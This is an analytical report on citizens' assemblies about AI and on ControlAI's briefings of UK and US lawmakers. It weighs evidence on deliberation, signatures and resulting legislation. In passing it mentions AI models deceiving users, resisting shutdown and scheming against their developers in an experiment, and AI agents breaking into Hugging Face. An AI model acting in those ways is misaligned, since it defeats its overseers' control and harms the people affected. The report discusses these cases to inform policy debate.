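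The participants may have differed from the general public before they deliberated. Chang and colleagues say their results apply to the general population, but YouGov recruited the 2023 participants from opt-in panels, and only 39% of those invited took part. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot. According to figures reported by Gizmodo, only a third of American adults had used one even months later, in the summer of 2024. Weighting by age and education would not remove that difference.

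The Americans who discussed AI glasses became more opposed to having no rules even as they became more positive about AI's effect on their own lives. Deliberation did not outweigh the wider change in public mood. The 2025 group ended at 47.2%, below where the 2023 group had started, although the two samples and subjects were different.

Stanford could test how much the topic affects people's views by randomly assigning them to discuss either AI products or the risk of losing control of AI, with briefings that both critics and developers had approved. If both groups became more positive about AI in general, the topic probably wouldn't explain the change.

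### Did anyone act on the results?

In early 2024, fake videos of well-known people such as Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang advertised scams on Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to match the population. They sat at tables of ten, with AI as the facilitator, and an idea could go further only if its proposer persuaded the other nine people at the table. In archive.tw's *Interview with Indo-Pacific journalists* (2025), Tang instead gives the figures as 100,000 texts and 450 people.

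The group wanted to label advertisements as probable scams unless the person shown had digitally signed them, and to make platforms liable for losses from unsigned ones. In another interview, published by archive.tw (2025), Tang says the deliberation took place in March and the legislature passed a Digital Signature Act in May and an Anti-Fraud Act in July, although no party had a majority. Tang says deepfake advertising had essentially disappeared by 2025.

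This is the clearest example of a government acting on a deliberation about AI, but the account comes from someone who helped organise it. Public anger about the scams might have produced similar laws anyway. Because nearly everyone opposes fraud, the group could concentrate on how to stop it. An assembly on slowing AI development would first have to decide whether the benefits of slowing it outweighed the drawbacks.

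Some events called assemblies don't choose their participants by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026, with 99 people from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university does not say that it drew any of them by lot. It uses "citizens' assembly" for a permanent body of randomly selected people, which the participants recommended the UK government set up. The event therefore shows what a group of interested people wanted, which can't be taken as the views of a cross-section of the public.

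| Event | Was catastrophic risk on the agenda? | Did organisers report testing knowledge? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly | In the earlier survey, but not directly in the proposals | No | No official response reported |
| Meta's 2023 chatbot forum | No | Yes | Meta treated it as feedback |
| Poll on Colorado's AI law | Not among the listed topics | Not in Stanford's summary | No action reported in the summary |
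| AI glasses forum | No | Yes | No commitment to act in the report |
| Industry-wide forum | Not among the published questions | Not in Stanford's summary | Companies welcomed it, and Stanford planned another for 2026 |
| Taiwan's assembly | No, it was about scams | Not in Tang's accounts | Two laws within about four months |
| Edinburgh's stakeholder event | Not among the published recommendations | No | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |

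The *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety will not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. These events are consistent with that prediction. The post also warns that a premature assembly could do harm. If a world assembly in the early 1970s had concluded that air pollution was important and climate change was a distant problem, governments might have kept citing that conclusion after the evidence changed. An assembly on AI could reduce this danger by setting a date to reconsider its advice.

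Putting catastrophic risk on the agenda would also steer members towards it. Organisers could instead have supporters and critics of the extinction argument each present their case, then let members decide how much more time to spend on it.

### What should an assembly decide?

Citizens have more authority on questions of value than on technical ones. Xiyue (2026) therefore argues, in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Xiyue considers them poorly suited to investigating technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

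The fourth task, responding to an emergency, falls in between. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance and leave officials to act within them. For example, members might agree that a regulator could shut down a data center for three days without a court order, as long as it published its reasons within a month. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an assembly could not have traced the attack in time, but it could have met beforehand to decide who had the power to switch the agents off, and afterwards to judge whether OpenAI had acted responsibly.

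Members still have to consider some technical questions. They can't sensibly decide whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable without some idea of what the figure means and how much experts disagree about it.

### The case for a global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. By September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore was arguing more specifically that a global assembly of such citizens could help AI companies and governments slow down together (Landemore, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Tang).

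That month Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the U.S. government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals, and the U.S. and Chinese governments fear each other.

They compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag, and chases hares only if they expect somebody else to leave.

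Suppose two countries can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks there is a 50% chance its rival will slow down can expect an average of 2 points from slowing down and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 80%, it can expect 3.2 from slowing down and 2.8 from racing, so it slows down. Each country will therefore slow down without being forced to if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two-thirds.

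Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Amodei and Altman have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which would help with verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Their essay proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

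The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, each country would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, and a trusted witness wouldn't help. Landemore and Tang think a lead isn't worth that much, because it might ruin everyone, including the country in the lead. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely may disagree.

An assembly's members could say how much risk they would accept, but they would still need evaluators to tell them whether a company was keeping its promises. Washington might doubt that members living in China could speak freely, and Beijing might distrust an assembly that relied on American evaluators.

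### Scale, speed, capture and authority

Even a well-run assembly involves very few people. A random group of 40 has a 45% chance of having no one from an occupation that makes up 2% of the population, so it could easily miss people whose jobs AI is replacing. With 400 members, that chance falls to about one in 3,000.

Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality was much larger than the Swiss deliberation, with over 6,000 participants in 32 countries, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can reproduce some effects of face-to-face meetings, which would make it easier to run thousands of groups at once. In 2004, Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a national "Deliberation Day", on which people across the country would meet in small groups before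 an election.

Most people would still hear only the assembly's result. For them it would be a cue, like the CAIS statement, but perhaps a more useful one, because the assembly's members would have studied the issue and would share the concerns of ordinary people. A survey experiment could test whether outsiders would trust an assembly on AI by attributing the same recommendation to an assembly, experts or nobody.

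Another worry is that deliberation is too slow, since AI can change a great deal while organisers are still inviting participants. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues in *AI governance* that slowing decisions just enough may help people make legitimate ones that take safety into account. Taiwan's experience suggests that a deliberation need not delay a law by much. But a group can prepare only for emergencies it has thought of, and its technical briefing may be out of date within months.

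Landemore offers a faster plan in an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots would first ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. National assemblies would follow if there was time, and then a global one. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, points to Engaged California, a state platform where people are already deliberating, with AI's help, about work and AI.

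The faster version makes it more likely that an interested party will capture the process. The chatbots can be very persuasive, and they belong to the companies whose conduct is under discussion. Landemore acknowledges the problem, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average respondent in a survey of 88 countries. She suggests having models from several companies check each other and letting people correct the draft in later stages. Models from different companies may share biases, though, so the human stages matter more.

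*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that sortition, or selection by lot, protects against capture, and other advocates say the same. A lottery makes it hard for a lobbyist to choose the members or cultivate them in advance, but whoever pays for the event can still choose the question. Meta picked the countries for its 2023 forum. At the forum on AI glasses, participants could reject particular ways of recording, but the published proposals did not include keeping such glasses off the market. One in five participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, though this doesn't prove that it had. A stronger safeguard would be for two organisers with opposing views to run separate groups on the same question and publish both results.

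The remaining objection is that nobody has to do what an assembly says. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes public consultation as a way for companies to understand what people expect, but doesn't commit them to following the advice. Companies can also use public input once and then drop it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased in some areas than the standard version. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution in January 2026, with contributions from some outside experts and the model.

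She compares her proposed global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. That threat would work only if the countries controlling the chips supported the assembly, and some of those countries are among the ones the assembly is meant to restrain.

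Making an assembly's decisions binding would create a different problem, since voters didn't elect its members and can't remove them. A parliament could keep the final decision but promise in advance to accept or reject each recommendation publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date. Assembly members would then know before giving up four days that parliament had to answer them.

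## What happens when campaigners brief lawmakers directly?

ControlAI, the British nonprofit that sponsors YouTube videos about AI risk, also briefs legislators directly, who can pass the laws that a citizens' assembly can only recommend. Since late 2024, its staff have met UK lawmakers one by one, told them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asked them to sign a statement. More than 100 have signed. People who work on AI policy disagree about what those signatures prove.

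### Is persuasion the easy step?

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, argued that most lawmakers have never rejected the case about extinction, because they have never heard it. He divides a campaigner's work into four steps:

- *Attention* means getting a lawmaker to listen.
- *Information* means explaining superintelligence, the risk of extinction and what could prevent it.
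- *Persuasion* means getting the lawmaker to care.
- *Action* means finding something useful that this particular lawmaker can do.

Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step, since lawmakers already want themselves and everyone else to survive. He thinks the other three steps hold campaigners back, because lawmakers have little time, most start out knowing almost nothing about the subject, and a backbencher can change very little alone.

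According to Alfour, many experts told ControlAI that politicians were not ready to hear about extinction and that it should start with current issues. The reasoning is that a lawmaker who thinks a campaigner is a crank won't agree to a second meeting, while one who starts by supporting safety tests may go further later. Some people also prefer the smaller steps in themselves. One of Alfour's critics thought that more support for Britain's AI Security Institute and better safety evaluations might achieve more than a campaign for an immediate moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour suspects that people like such plans because they avoid an awkward conversation. He also thinks it is dishonest for people who fear extinction not to mention it to politicians.

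Before it began briefing lawmakers, ControlAI ran several short campaigns, including one about deepfakes, then raised money for a long campaign about superintelligence and extinction. Alfour says this campaign used traditional methods at first, with unclear results, and made noticeable progress only once the briefings began. ControlAI was already campaigning about extinction by then, so the personal meetings may have mattered more than the choice of message.

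### What ControlAI told lawmakers

The fullest account of the briefings is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who gave them. It covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only their staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the total, the House of Lords 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so it wrote to people who had never heard of it and kept writing until they answered.

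In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes opening with the CAIS statement instead of an argument of her own, because she thought an unknown policy adviser lacked the authority to make such a claim convincingly. Before explaining why the signatories were worried, she handed over the list of their names, said who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and pointed out the heads of the AI companies.

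She began by explaining how developers train AI. Lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. She described an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers, and compared AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public uses them. To show that voters cared, she brought press articles and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

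García Martínez also prepared for objections. If a lawmaker suspected company leaders of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, she pointed out that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. One parliamentarian said a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez advises responding to such claims by asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm.

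She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Her estimate comes from conversations rather than a test, but it supports Alfour's view that many lawmakers lack basic information.

By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, which contains the word "extinction". When ControlAI first showed it to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing that word. By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. A milder text might have attracted more people, but ControlAI reports no test of one.

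The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and signatures came faster. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt whether existing laws were adequate.

### What a signature means

The UK statement has three short paragraphs, and they commit a signatory to quite different things.

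| What the paragraph says, in brief | What a signatory has to believe |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | That they said it, which nobody disputes |
| Specialised AI is useful, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security | That superintelligence would be dangerous, though not that it would cause extinction |
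| Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks by introducing the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful AI | That the government should keep its promise |

An MP who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the statement without contradiction. The statement also does not mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI now advocates. Some signatories have since called for a ban, but a signature by itself shows only support for regulation.

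In February 2026 a critic of Alfour counted 35 MPs, out of 650 in the Commons, among the 112 lawmakers who had signed. That month 33 MPs signed a motion asking the government to restrict chatbots that could harm people's mental health. The critic concluded that getting about 35 MPs to sign something against AI was neither very hard nor very important. ControlAI's subject was harder to explain, since everybody already knew what a chatbot was, but the comparison suggests that signing is a small commitment for an MP. The critic also searched for what five randomly chosen signatories had said about AI. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, the critic found either nothing or comments on subjects such as deepfakes and data centers.

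Another critic argued that informing lawmakers may be enough to get them to sign a vague statement, but that passing a law that costs companies a lot of money requires lawmakers who firmly believe the case for it. Alfour replied to his critics that his point was narrower. Experts had said politicians could not discuss extinction, and more than 100 politicians had now signed a text about it. He agreed that the laws had not followed, and said he wanted a series of public commitments, each harder than the last.

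The reply counts against the experts' prediction, but it does not show that persuasion is easy, because most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed did not sign. Some may have had reasons unrelated to the argument, such as a government post that limited what they could endorse in public, but others may have understood the argument and found it unconvincing.

ControlAI also had no comparison group, so nobody can subtract the signatures it would have gotten without the briefings. Suppose it invited a random 200 of 400 MPs it had never contacted to a briefing. Fifty accept and 24 of them sign, while nobody who declines does. Among the 200 who weren't invited, ten sign anyway because of the news or a colleague. The success rate per briefing would be 48%, but the invitations would have produced only about 14 of the 24 signatures.

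### Was the campaign unusually successful?

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author published a more favourable assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is not independent. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. By their count, the campaign had 125 signatories by May 5, including 93 from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

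If that rate applies to the roughly 160 meetings ControlAI reports, it accounts for about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so probably came from people who signed before a briefing or without one, so they provide little evidence about the effect of briefings.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The ranking depends on who is counted. The table covers only MPs and uses the assessment's figures for ControlAI and the three campaigns most like it in asking MPs to back a specific demand.

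| Campaign | Demand | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

ControlAI was therefore about as fast as Zero Hour and slower than the other two. If we count from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, the period is 20 months and the rate is even lower. The result is still impressive, because ControlAI had only about three people briefing UK politicians on a subject few of them knew. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of its campaign. When the People's Pledge started, polls already showed majority support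 for a referendum.

The assessment goes further and calls ControlAI's work among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Signatures support that conclusion only if they lead to policy. The Big Ask, which was followed by the Climate Change Act in 2008, had signatures from 64% of MPs, whereas ControlAI had about 7%.

### From signatures to a proposed law

Some supporters have done more than sign. García Martínez reports that in December 2025 MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised the danger in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. Alfour cited these debates as evidence of progress. His critic answered that the Lords has limited power and debates five to ten subjects every working day.

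The most concrete result came on March 18, when MPs from several parties proposed adding a "kill switch" to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel draft the proposal, new clause 12, which appears in full in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause would let the government give a minister the power to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days of using the power.

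ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. The clause requires a report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, and it mentions "superintelligent AI" only as one of the causes the report must consider. It would not stop a company from building such a system.

The Commons debated the bill on June 16. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three proposed changes and rejected them all. New clause 12, which put the campaign's idea before Parliament, was not one of the three, so MPs have not yet voted on it and the bill left the Commons without it. An amendment paper for the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the bill has since moved to the House of Lords, where a supporter could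 propose the clause again.

### Is a briefing that ends in a request informing or persuading?

ControlAI describes its work as informing lawmakers, and the briefings do include information. A parliamentarian who learns that AI developers can't fully predict what their systems will do is better able to judge any AI law, including one that ControlAI opposes. García Martínez also advises campaigners to give the same message to every party, to say how certain they are, and to admit when a question is outside their expertise.

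However, she chose her material to lead to a signature. By the tests that separate informing from persuading, her briefings were persuasion, though they contained a good deal of information. Her accounts describe the experts who fear extinction and how to answer doubts about them, but do not mention presenting the best case made by experts who think the danger is remote. She also treats a signature as evidence that a lawmaker understands the issue. By that measure, a briefing would fail if the lawmaker understood everything and decided not to sign, even though it had informed them.

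*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which reports an experiment on campaigning, draws a similar line between informing and persuading. In its "informational" version, the campaigner explains the campaign's position, answers questions and leaves listeners to decide what to do with the information. ControlAI's meetings might fit that description until ControlAI asks for a signature.

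Open persuasion can still help lawmakers, who often learn by comparing advocates with opposing interests. Using government records, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and technology companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. But many of the MPs ControlAI briefed may not have heard anyone argue the other side, because ControlAI mostly met backbenchers while the companies mostly met ministers, and a company that comes to discuss data centers may never mention extinction.

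Some of the growth in signatures may also come from lawmakers signing because others had. The briefings open with a list of famous names, and later supporters also had the names of parliamentary colleagues to reassure them. Signatures given for that reason add little evidence that the argument is sound. ControlAI could check how much its supporters learned by calling them a month later and asking why some experts expect people to lose control of AI and others don't. It could also end a random half of its briefings without asking for a signature, to see whether those lawmakers ask more questions or raise more doubts.

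### What experiments with legislators have found

In the largest experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six versions at random. The email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only gave the think tank's background, and it stressed either technological competition or ethics. Every version invited the legislator to an online seminar. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions as one example the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

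Engagement meant clicking a link, signing up for the seminar or attending it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had responded to the background email, about 13% would have responded to either of the others. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition.

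Penn State researchers tested a similar question in five randomised trials about substance use, each involving between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports a possible advantage for stories, but the researchers had chosen legislators who already championed the issue. Schiff and Schiff wrote to everyone, so their result is a better guide to how lawmakers who have never thought about AI would respond.

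Their experiment supports part of Alfour's argument. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, as one would expect if many lacked information. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, so the lawmakers who most need a briefing may be the hardest to reach. But the emails did not focus on extinction. Schiff and Schiff also measured neither understanding nor votes, and a legislator can click on a story about a wrongful arrest without supporting any particular law.

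Adam Zelizer's research comes closer to what ControlAI does. He briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature in person, on behalf of a group of legislators (Niskanen Center, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*). He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each member he briefed. About a quarter of the legislators therefore heard his briefing on any given bill, and he could compare their positions with everyone else's. When he published the experiment in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), there was little direct evidence that information changes which policies legislators support, although many theories of lobbying assume it does. He concluded that a lack of information does keep legislators from taking positions.

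Zelizer's result is encouraging for anyone who briefs lawmakers, but his briefings covered ordinary state bills. A proposal to stop the world's richest companies from building their next product would meet far more resistance. ControlAI could use his method by preparing briefings on several AI policies, from incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence, and giving each lawmaker two of them, chosen at random.

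### What Congress did after the summer of 2026

ControlAI has also worked in Washington since mid-2025 and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. According to the assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, by May 2026 it had reached 18 members of Congress in person and staff at more than 90 congressional offices.

Events then drew more attention to the danger within weeks than the briefings had in a year. After the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people who knew about the talks said Coxon's warning was a large part of the reason. Earlier briefings may have helped some offices understand the news, but nobody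 has compared the offices that ControlAI visited with the rest.

| Who | Proposal | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | A bipartisan AI safety bill | Talks had stalled by September 29 |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | An AI safety bill | They pressed congressional leaders for a vote |
| John Kennedy | An AI kill switch | He had no timetable for a vote |
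| Bernie Sanders | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development | He had no timetable for a vote |

The row on Hawley and Blumenthal draws on *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), and the missing timetables come from *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The senators had plenty of information by then, and several plainly believed that the danger called for a law, but they had not agreed on what it should say. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one idea under discussion, which was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in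 Senate* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. The only measure with a plausible chance before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Both sides of the dispute over strategy can cite the delay. Alfour can argue that politicians now discuss extinction openly and that the remaining obstacle is getting them to act, while his critics can answer that the president and many legislators still need persuading, and that persuading them was always going to be the hard part. California, where the governor was willing to sign, did pass two laws that month, one on outside assessment of advanced models and one on AI auditors.

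Campaigners can also warn frankly about extinction while making a moderate demand. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told the Senate that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for binding government standards and independent testing but did not ask for a ban. ControlAI's UK statement combined a warning and a demand in much the same way, so its success is better evidence that lawmakers will sign a text that mentions extinction than that they will vote for the prohibition ControlAI wants.

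By December the bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Three House members had founded a group on AI safety, and one of them, George Whitesides, rejected what he called a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. Sanders and Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a pause. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have turned to preventing AI's worst harms, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Their bills will still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
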